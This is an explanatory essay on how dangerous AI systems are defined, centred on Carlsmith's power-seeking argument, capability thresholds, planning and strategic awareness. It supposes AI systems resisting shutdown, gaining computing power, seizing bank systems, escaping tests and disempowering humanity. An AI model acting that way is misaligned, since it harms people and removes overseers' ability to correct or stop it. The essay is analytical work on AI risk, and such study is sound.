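# Defining dangerous AI systems: capability, planning, strategic awareness and alien motives, and how the definition shapes arguments about risk

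## What a definition of dangerous AI is for

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe concern only some AI systems. Writers who worry about human extinction, or about people permanently losing control of their future, have in mind systems that are more capable and more independent than spam filters or film recommenders, but they define this class differently. The definition affects how soon anyone could build such a system, how many there will be, and how dangerous a typical one is. Two people who disagree about the risk from "advanced AI" may therefore be talking about different systems.

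An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by a permanent loss of control over its future. This wording comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of the philosophical debate, uses the broader term "catastrophic risk", which also covers globally devastating harm that falls short of this. A war that killed a tenth of the world's people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a catastrophe in the survey's sense, but probably not an existential one.

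Misalignment is unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives rather than from a lack of ability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market. If it loses money because it misjudges a share price, the loss is unintended, but the system is not misaligned, because it was trying to do what its designers wanted. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation.

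Most misalignment would not threaten anyone's long-term future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. People could get hurt. But the system is not trying to take over more computers or to stop its operators from replacing it, so the power it already has limits the damage. He worries instead about power-seeking, which is acting to gain or keep means that serve many objectives, such as money, computing power or freedom from shutdown.

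The usual explanation for why a machine would seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including power. Money is an everyday example, since it is useful both to someone who wants to endow a hospital and to someone who wants to surf all year. Carlsmith remarks that few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is rarely worthwhile, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Bales and colleagues point out that an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems could also use money, to pay for research assistants or computing time. A system whose goal is to do nothing needs no money, so defenders of the claim apply it to a wide variety of goals, but not to all of them.

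### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, assembles these pieces into an argument with six premises. It makes a good test case because it says openly which systems it is about. In plain words, it holds that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are capable, make plans and understand power (he calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware").
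2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems will meet situations in which they do seek power in unintended ways, and together they will do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
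5. This power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, calls the premises Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

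A system belongs to the APS class if it meets three conditions:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as research, hacking, strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power would bring about.

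Premise 1 introduces the class of dangerous systems, and the later premises refer to the same class. Loosening the three conditions that define it therefore makes the Possibility premise easier to accept and the Disempowerment premise harder to accept, because weaker systems are easier to build but less able to take over the world.

### Three jobs for a definition

A definition of dangerous AI can serve as a premise in an argument, specify the event that a forecast predicts, or determine when a rule applies. Wording that suits one of these uses can fail badly in another.

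When a definition is used in an argument, the reader has to see why systems with the stated properties would lead to the stated harm. Some vagueness matters little. Carlsmith, for example, admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise and invites readers to substitute a more precise one, since his discussion does not depend heavily on the details.

A definition used for forecasting must be precise enough that people who disagreed beforehand can agree afterwards on whether the event took place. Carlsmith attaches probabilities to his premises to communicate his best guesses, and says the premises are not precise enough to "forecast" in the sense that matters for prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The trillion-dollar figure in premise 4, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, comes closest, because economists could at least try to add up such a sum. But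 they would also have to decide whether the damage came from problems with the systems' objectives, and Carlsmith says he has no rigorous way to decide that. He also warns that overly exact wording can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

A definition used in a rule has to let an official or a company decide whether a particular system is covered, preferably before release. Agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense does this badly, and he expressly declines to assume that anyone can easily tell whether a given system plans. His argument needs only the claim that such systems will exist, but a statute that relied on the concept would leave developers with no way of knowing whether it covered them. Any competent engineer could apply a rule that covers every system trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. That threshold would add almost nothing as a premise in an argument about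 risk, because the amount of computation does not explain why a system would seek power. Legislators might still adopt it as a rough stand-in for what they care about.

Definitions of "loss of control", a neighbouring term, also depend on their purpose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) was written to grade published experiments. It defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, then narrows its review to systems that actively resist oversight and seek power. This excludes what the paper calls passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until nobody can effectively oversee them. The exclusion is sensible for a review of laboratory tests, since testing a model will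 not show how readily a society delegates, but it would leave a large gap in any government policy that copied the wording.

There is also no standard definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveys governance documents and research papers and finds their definitions of loss of control too diverse to yield a common one, since some concern control and others oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that such works describe the loss of control without defining control. It also argues that disruption alone can cause humans to lose control, without any AI system gaining it. If so, a definition of dangerous AI that covers only power-seeking systems omits some that could cause humans to lose control.

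### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for danger if no system is dangerous without it, and sufficient if every system that meets it is dangerous. For example, oxygen is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient.

Carlsmith says he errs on the side of necessary conditions. He wants the class to contain the systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, and he accepts that it will also contain weaker systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively. He asks readers to remember this when they assign probabilities. The first APS system would not be the first system able to disempower humanity, and a reader who confuses the two will overestimate the risk. His conditions are also not strictly necessary. He concedes in a footnote that systems outside the class might also seek power in misaligned ways, which is one reason he treats his overall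 estimate as a lower bound.

Carlsmith has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. His discussion of how systems might gain power suggests a reason, which is that success depends on the opposition as well as on the system. The same hacking skill might defeat all of one decade's defences but very few of the next decade's. A weaker system might be enough in a world full of automated factories and laboratories, because there is more for it to seize. A fixed capability threshold can therefore become too low or too high even if the systems themselves stay the same.

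A rule that applies to every system meeting the necessary conditions for danger will cover many harmless systems, while a rule that applies only to systems meeting sufficient conditions will miss some dangerous ones. For someone drafting a rule, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Covering harmless systems does little harm if the rule only requires developers to run some tests, but it is a serious problem if the rule bans those systems outright.

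### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from research on other kinds of disaster to describe how the danger from AI depends on circumstances. It treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the set of attributes that might make a system intrinsically dangerous. Exposure is the setting in which people deploy the system, or the extent of the area the hazard could affect. Vulnerability depends on how well prepared we are to avoid or limit the harm.

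A definition of a class of systems mostly captures hazard. If one copy of a program runs on an isolated computer and another has a bank account and control of a laboratory, the risks differ enormously, but any definition based on the program's own properties puts both copies in the same class. Matteucci and colleagues deliberately accept this limit. They write about "Property X", their label for the cluster of agency, planning and strategic awareness that they consider intrinsically dangerous, and set aside systems with little of it, even those that could do harm in a badly protected setting. They say that regulators must also consider how people might use a system and how ready organisations are to respond to signs of danger.

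Carlsmith's argument divides the three elements among different premises. The APS conditions in premise 1 describe the hazard. Premise 4 covers exposure, through the situations that deployed systems actually encounter, and premise 5 covers vulnerability, through whether people manage to contain the damage. This arrangement is sound because a sceptic can accept the description of the systems and still dispute the forecast about the world's response. But the separation is not perfectly clean. Advanced capability means beating humans at tasks that confer power in *today's* world, so the definition of the system includes a fact about its setting. If strong defences made hacking useless, a system that excelled only at hacking would no longer meet the definition, even if its code had not changed.

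### Four tests

A reader can put any proposed definition through four tests, whichever job it is meant for.

A definition of dangerous AI must not be circular. "AI that causes a catastrophe" is circular because it names the result that the argument is supposed to predict. With that definition, Carlsmith's premise 1 would say that people will become able to build AI that causes a catastrophe, which assumes the catastrophe before the later premises have shown how it would come about. Carlsmith makes this point about transformative AI, a common term for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that disempowered everyone would qualify, but he is trying to forecast that transformation, and he writes that "it's the result, not the cause". He grants that one can talk about AI systems that end up causing catastrophes without mentioning agency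 or objectives, but one would still have to explain why anybody should expect systems to behave like that. Defining AI by its outcome is less of a problem when the outcome is the event being forecast. Carlsmith thinks the probability of permanent human disempowerment has a clearer meaning than the probabilities of his separate premises. Circularity can also be less obvious. Matteucci and colleagues first introduce Property X as whatever makes an advanced AI system dangerous, which makes it trivially true that Property X is dangerous. The claim gains content only when they list agency, planning and strategic awareness as the likely components of Property X.

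People must also be able to check whether a system meets the definition before any harm occurs. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that feature in accounts of how people might lose control of AI, among them agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered its full scope, and gave results that would carry over to real use. They judged the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the properties, "speculative" for a system's ability to replicate itself, and "weakly implausible" for situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. These labels are grades of the evidence, not probabilities. Stricter scoring would have changed the rating for situational awareness to "highly implausible", and more generous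 scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". No study did well on carrying over to real use, and the reviewers suspect that no study of the most dangerous properties responsibly could. A fully realistic test of whether a system can escape, for example, would give it a chance to escape. The review covers models up to mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken, but better models do not remove that obstacle. Property X is no easier to check. Matteucci and colleagues concede that it has no agreed definition and that nobody can yet measure it directly. They expect experts to rate the same systems similarly, which would help, but they offer only their own ratings as an illustration.

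Each condition in the definition should support at least one premise of the argument, which can be tested by removing the condition and checking whether any premise is weakened. Without strategic awareness, a system might plan brilliantly but not recognize that power over people would help it, so instrumental convergence would give no reason to expect it to seek power. Without advanced capability, the system might try to gain power and fail. A requirement that the system be conscious would not pass this test, because removing it leaves every premise intact. Bales and colleagues also say that the argument does not assume that AI systems will become conscious or acquire personhood, only that they will be very good at tasks that are useful for gaining power. A condition that supports no premise narrows the class of dangerous systems, and may reassure people, for no good reason.

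Finally, the terms of a definition have to keep the same meaning throughout an argument. Thorstad finds the most serious problems here, beginning with "misalignment". Some writers apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Carlsmith applies it to behaviour. In either sense, a system that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and it would be no surprise if developers deployed many systems with flaws that small. The conclusion that misaligned systems would disempower humanity requires far more drastic misalignment, for instance systems that hardly treat human disempowerment as bad, and evidence of mild misalignment does not show that such systems are likely.

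The meaning of "instrumental convergence" can shift in the same way. It is one thing to claim that power would help an agent reach its goals, a stronger claim that the agent will pursue power, and a much stronger one that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad gives the example that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. His criticism does not show that Carlsmith's conclusion is false, and Carlsmith partly guards against the shift by treating Power-Seeking (premise 4) and Disempowerment (premise 5) as separate premises, each with its own probability. But a reader who accepts premise 4 because power is useful for almost any goal still needs another reason to accept premise 5.

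## How capable the system must be

Advanced capability is the first condition for an APS system, and Carlsmith requires less of it than most other writers do. Some of them have in mind a machine that outthinks entire research institutes, while a machine that was only the best hacker in the world could meet Carlsmith's condition.

### The competing bars

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His definition is stronger than this argument needs, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing AI would set off the same process. *Trust and Cooperation*, which traces the idea from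 Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other recent writers, objects that discussions of it pay less attention to the forces that slow exponential growth, such as limited resources.

Bostrom's superintelligence, from his 2014 book of that name, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In an argument about catastrophe, this high bar makes it easier to defend the claim that the system could overpower people, because a system far better than them at strategy, persuasion, research and engineering would have no obvious weakness for them to exploit. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a higher bar. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough scale, they suggest that it should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated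 experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and finish about ten times faster. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not count because it is superhuman in only one domain.

A dangerous system can be defined by its power. Cappelen and Goldstein, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful, and if they become extremely powerful they will destroy humanity. Because these systems are powerful by definition, nobody can object that they might be clever but helpless. But defending the first premise also requires showing that better capabilities will bring extreme power.

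"Human-level AI" has several meanings. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a human, a system that can do anything a given human can do, and a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He prefers the third. The second is unclear unless it specifies which human. A system that matched an average adult at everything would be a poor physicist, while one that matched the best human at everything would surpass any individual who has ever lived. The automation standard does not require a single system to do everything. It also takes account of cost, so a machine that did a lawyer's work for ten times the lawyer's fee would not meet it.

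Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, notes that experts disagree over whether AGI is decades away or already here. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the definitions that companies use. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with the best human, a random one or the average. Leaked documents also revealed a financial definition, under which Microsoft and OpenAI would recognise AGI only after ChatGPT had generated 100 billion dollars in profit. That figure measures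 commercial success more than ability, since a mediocre system could reach it if it had no competitors, and a brilliant one could not if its makers gave it away.

The argument for using generality as the bar is that a system able to learn new tasks can acquire whatever skill its situation requires, so nobody has to guess in advance which skills are dangerous. The AI researcher François Chollet, whose work Fletcher and Khan discuss, similarly defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that developers can get good performance on a known task by using enough data. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. The difference matters for danger because a slow learner already trained to hack is a more immediate threat than a fast learner that has never encountered a computer network.

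Transformative AI is defined by its results, so the definition is hard to apply before those results arrive. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a version that people could test sooner. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This threshold suits questions about the economy, but Carlsmith points out that disempowerment does not require any particular rate of economic growth. By the same reasoning, it does not require AI that can do half of the world's paid work.

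Carlsmith requires much less breadth. A system need only be superior at *some* power-granting tasks, and it may consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they more or less fully automate those tasks. But the standard on those tasks is high, so a system of median human ability at everything would lack advanced capability, even though some definitions would count it as an AGI. Such a system will probably never exist. Genewein and colleagues observe that current models are already superhuman in many respects, so the first AGI will be too.

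He regards human-level AI, superintelligence and AGI as stronger conditions than his argument needs. Superhuman hacking or persuasion might be enough to make power-seeking a serious threat, even in a system that was bad at many other tasks. If he had to be more precise, he would choose the automation standard, but he thinks the threat could arise before AI meets it. The drawback of his looser condition is that it also includes some weak systems.

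More importantly, he concedes in a footnote that the broad picture behind his argument, that creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is playing with fire, may require fuller automation of human thinking than his condition implies. Readers persuaded by this picture should therefore check whether it still persuades them when the system is superhuman only at, say, engineering.

### Attempts at measurement

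Some researchers have replaced the single bar with a scale. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate a system's performance and its generality separately. They measure performance mostly against adults who have the relevant skill:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
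| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

At each level a system can be narrow or general, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. This is clearer than a single threshold, but Fletcher and Khan note that it leaves open which tasks should count and how to sample them. For someone worried about catastrophe, the choice of tasks matters most, because two systems could both be competent and general when only one might be good at hacking.

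*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) scores AI systems as a percentage, using a well-educated adult as the standard. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model of human intelligence. Ten domains count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored a little under 60%, with full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage.

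The choice to weight the ten domains equally produces odd results. A system could score 90% while being unable to remember yesterday's work, which would rule it out for most long projects. None of the domains is hacking, persuasion or strategy, although several contribute to those skills. A developer could raise a system's score by improving its hearing without making it noticeably more dangerous.

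A mathematical definition can avoid the comparison with humans altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They picture an agent that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its score is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
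- μ (mu) is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, depending on what has happened so far. The rewards define the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward stays within a fixed limit.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
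- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the weighted rewards over every environment in E.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula that also fits those four numbers gives 58. The weights fall steeply as environments become more complex. If one environment takes 20 more bits to describe than another, success in it counts about a million times less.

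Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore gets a very low score. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations, because that program can pick up some pattern in almost any environment. This ranking is sensible for generality but would be poor for danger. A system that could break into any bank and do nothing else would presumably also rank below the basic program, since a realistic computer network takes a long program to describe. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes how heavily the formula weights the simplest problems. No one can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating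 real agents directly.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as a guide. It implies that intelligence is a continuum, with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins as long as the two are far apart. Their working definitions go back to comparing AI with humans, and they acknowledge that this threshold moves as better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Restricting the human experts to the technology of 2010 rules this out. Carlsmith's phrase "the best humans" raises the same problem, since a hacker with the latest AI tools is harder to outperform than one without them.

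*General intelligence requires rethinking exploration* rejects the idea of degrees of general intelligence because there are infinitely many computable tasks. It compares systems only on a chosen set of tasks. System A is more general than system B if A performs above some threshold on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every task where B is above the threshold. Many pairs of systems can't be ranked under this rule. For example, if one system is excellent at hacking and very poor at management, and the other is the reverse, neither is more general.

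### Influence over other agents

*Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) proposes replacing AGI with a concept based on influence. It argues that the usual concept of AGI leaves out how other agents affect what an AI agent can do and how it behaves. The paper develops a formal model of "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to influence a class of similar multi-agent environments. The Legg-Hutter score, by comparison, measures reward across all computable environments.

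A system's influence depends heavily on the other agents around it. A trading program might move prices easily in a market full of human traders but have almost no effect in a market full of equally fast programs, even though its code and its score on any fixed test would be the same. Considering a range of similar environments also guards against reading too much into one success. Moving prices on one quiet afternoon shows little about a program's influence unless it could do the same in many markets, against different competitors.

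A system with high power-intelligence is dangerous in the paper's sense only if it also has relations with other agents that might give it an incentive to harm them. The paper examines three such relations: competition, dependence and complementarity. Electricity can illustrate how each could matter. Suppose a powerful AI system runs in a data centre next to a city.

- Competition: if there is too little electricity for both, every megawatt that the city uses is one the system cannot have, so it has a reason to push the city aside.
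- Dependence: if the system needs human engineers to repair the power lines, harming them would threaten its own supply. That protection disappears once robots can do the repairs. Dependence in the opposite direction is a danger to people, because a city that relies on the system to run its hospitals is in a weak position to resist it.
- Complementarity: if the system and the engineers produce more electricity together than either could alone, both gain from cooperating. The system's reason to cooperate lasts only as long as the engineers still add something.

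This approach explains why a very capable system might be safe for years and then become dangerous without any change to its code. It also makes systems harder to classify before release, because an inspector would have to predict who will depend on a system and who will compete with it. The definition also includes an incentive to do harm, which Carlsmith leaves to later premises, so a sceptic about that incentive has to dispute whether any system will meet the definition.

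### A hacker that cannot run a project

A hypothetical system shows how much the capability thresholds differ. Suppose it is better than any human at hacking and mathematics, but when put in charge of a months-long project, such as opening a factory, it loses track of its plans and repeats finished work. At other cognitive tasks, it is about as good as a typical professional.

| Bar | Does the system clear it? | Reason |
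|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | No | People are better at running long projects |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | It greatly exceeds humans in only two domains |
| ASI, as Genewein and colleagues define it | No | Large teams of experts would beat it at most tasks |
| Human-level AI, as a system that can do whatever a given human can | No, if the human can run a long project | It cannot |
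| Human-level AI, as machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply | No | Employers would still need people for much of their work |
| AGI, as median ability on most cognitive tasks | Yes | "Most" allows for exceptions |
| AGI, as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Probably not | It only equals typical workers at most jobs |
| AGI, as a score of 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | It would probably lose marks for long-term memory |
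| Transformative AI | Unknown | The answer depends on what happens to the economy |
| Advanced capability, as Carlsmith defines it | Yes | Hacking is one of his power-granting tasks |
| High power-intelligence | It depends | Its influence varies with the skill of the people defending the networks |

The Legg-Hutter score has no threshold for deciding whether a system is capable enough to meet the definition. Skill in mathematics alone would be a weaker reason than skill in hacking to classify a system as having advanced capability, because mathematics confers power mainly through research and engineering.

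The system meets Carlsmith's bar for capability, but whether it could help disempower humanity is less clear. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that gaps in ability need not matter. An AI system that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay or persuade someone to do it. A superhuman hacker could presumably steal enough money to hire managers.

However, it is harder to hire someone to run a project than to solve a puzzle. Someone has to choose the managers, notice when they fail or cheat, and keep the purpose secret for months, which is itself a long project. A system that can't manage this could still do enormous damage in a single night, but to seize power and keep it, it would probably need help from another system or from people who shared its aims. Carlsmith's condition allows for such help because it concerns the combined threat from many systems. When estimating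 the risk from one system alone, it is sensible to add the ability to sustain a plan to the required capabilities.

### From intelligence to power

Any bar based on intelligence alone requires a further argument that a very intelligent system could take power. People often argue this by saying that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, not because they are stronger. Carlsmith finds the analogy suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. A lone, uneducated human might fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and the most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology. He answers that AI systems can also form groups and use technology, and that a corporation entirely of AI systems would not have the limitations or the values of human staff.

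Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". If it means the ability to achieve goals, as it does for Legg and Hutter, a highly intelligent agent is by definition good at achieving its goals. Carlsmith uses the word for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and says he does not mean "achieving objectives". In his sense, the claim that intelligence brings power needs a separate argument. Someone who argues that machines will achieve whatever they aim for because they are getting better at reasoning may have switched from Carlsmith's meaning to Legg and Hutter's.

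Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from success in a particular case. In one example, a stranger lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and points to each in turn, and the player answers "yes" or "no". For the first twelve notes, answering "yes" wins the note. An intelligent player therefore says "yes" to the thirteenth, and the stranger shoots him. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. An AI system that tried to seize power would face a similar problem, because it could not rehearse the attempt in the real world and might not know about every defence.

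*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger. A full explanation must also show how the system would exert influence, why safeguards would fail, and how the harm would become permanent. *Trust and Cooperation* points out that even an AI system well below human intelligence would be an existential threat if people put it in control of something like nuclear weapons. A capability threshold therefore cannot cover every dangerous use of AI, though this is no objection to Carlsmith, who is concerned with systems that take power nobody intended them to have.

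Some critics believe that physical and economic limits will prevent intelligence from turning into overwhelming power. Genewein and colleagues list several physical limits: signals cannot travel faster than light, building things takes time and materials, and experiments on living organisms cannot be hurried unless someone can simulate them accurately. These limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but the group concedes that knowing them is not enough to tell whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. The limits also allow for machines far more capable than humans. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and computer chips, which run about ten million times faster.

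The economic and social limits are a more serious obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so an AI system should be compared with groups of people who have AI of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, criticises predictions of an all-powerful AGI in *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025). According to Neuroscience News, he thinks that society shapes how far AI can go, and that computer scientists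 are often poor judges of a technology's social and political implications.

Carlsmith's bar avoids part of this objection because it does not assume that intelligence in general leads to power. A system meets it only by excelling at tasks that already give people power, so the definition includes a way for the system to gain it. Skill at hacking, for example, explains how a system could take control of a bank's computers in a way that skill at mathematics does not. This reply works best for hacking and persuasion, which need no factory or laboratory. It works less well for scientific research, where a new drug still has to go through trials, and for business strategy, where it can take months to learn whether a decision was right.

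Significant power is much less than the power to disempower humanity. The world's best hackers, generals and lobbyists have influence, and none of them rules the world, partly because other people resist them. That resistance will be stronger if those people have AI too. Physical and economic limits are therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI systems could have advanced capability, but a better reason to doubt the Disempowerment premise. How much doubt they justify depends on who adopts AI first. Slow adoption gives defenders time to prepare, but it favours attackers if power companies and banks adopt AI more slowly than the systems attacking them improve.

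## Planning and strategic awareness

A program could be better than any human at finding security flaws and only report them. It would meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability but have no use for power. His other two conditions, agentic planning and strategic awareness, identify the systems that might use such a skill to gain power. Instrumental convergence is a claim only about agents that choose actions for their consequences.

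### Choosing by consequences

Carlsmith takes a familiar kind of human thinking as his model. Someone plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. Such thinking has three steps:

1. The planner uses a model of the world to predict what each available action would cause.
2. It rates the predicted outcomes by some criterion, which may be very complicated.
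3. It chooses an action whose outcome rates highly, and carries it out.

A traveller wants to arrive tomorrow. She knows that flying takes hours and driving takes days, so she books a flight. If a storm closes the airport, she books another flight from a nearby city. Her objective is the same, but her beliefs about the world have changed, so she acts differently. Anyone who knows what she wants and what she believes can predict this, even without having seen her cope with a storm.

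Some programs plan by searching through possible sequences of actions and scoring each one, or by working backwards from the desired result. Carlsmith does not require this. People dispute whether even human brains work this way, but he thinks the dispute does not matter as long as brains do something close enough for us to predict behaviour by assuming that they do. He applies the same standard to AI, so a system could still be planning even if an engineer looked inside it and found nothing resembling a list of plans.

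Finding that a system runs on simple rules would not settle whether it plans. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is a reflex, roughly "if hot, then pull", rather than a plan. But all complex thinking, including planning a trip, consists of many small steps of this kind. Carlsmith treats similarity to human planning as a matter of degree, depending on how sophisticated and flexible the system's models and plans are.

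His standard leaves out a good deal that other writers associate with dangerous agents:

- An explicit utility function. The system need not contain a formula that scores every outcome, and it need not behave as if it were maximising one.
- Long-term goals. Its objectives can be short-term or complicated, and they can differ from one situation to another.
- Constant planning. It may plan only after someone gives it a task, and have no objectives between tasks.
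- A single planner. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself.
- Self-modification. It need not be able to rewrite itself or to learn after its developers have released it.
- A wide range of actions. Even a system that can only answer questions may count, which bears on the later debate over tools.

This makes it hard to object to the class of agentic planners on the grounds that real AI systems do not resemble the idealized agents of economic theory. It also means that we can infer less about a system from its being in the class. A system that plans for ten minutes at a time, and only on request, is an agentic planner, but it has much less reason to seek power than one that pursues a goal for years.

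MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game such as chess or Go and uses it to plan its moves, meets Carlsmith's definition of planning. So do AlphaGo and, as far as Carlsmith understands them, various self-driving cars. A thermostat does not, because it keeps a room at a steady temperature without predicting what the heater will do and picking the better result. Carlsmith likes the word "planning" partly because people are less tempted to say that a thermostat or a microwave is planning to do something than that it is "trying" to. A forest fire doesn't meet the definition either, although it brings about one kind of outcome fairly reliably and so meets many proposed definitions of agency.

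A system that writes out a plan is itself planning, in Carlsmith's sense, only if it chooses the words to bring about some outcome. If a user asks a language model for an excellent business plan, the model may describe sensible steps towards a profit, but those are steps for the company to take. The model's own action is to produce words, and it may produce them because they resemble the business plans in its training data.

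Other systems are harder to classify. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, carries out flexible strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith considers it an open question whether the program represents the long-term consequences of its moves. He says much the same about text predictors like GPT-3, which might do some planning that isn't visible in the text they generate. He lists a lack of clarity about such concepts among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

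### Knowing what power would do

Strategic awareness is a condition on the model that the planner uses. Carlsmith gives two questions that such a model should be able to answer about as well as a human could:

- What would happen if I had access to more computing power?
- What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off?

AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board and can't represent either question. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too. As he understands them, they combine a simple map for choosing a route with short-term predictions of what other road users will do, and neither is broad enough.

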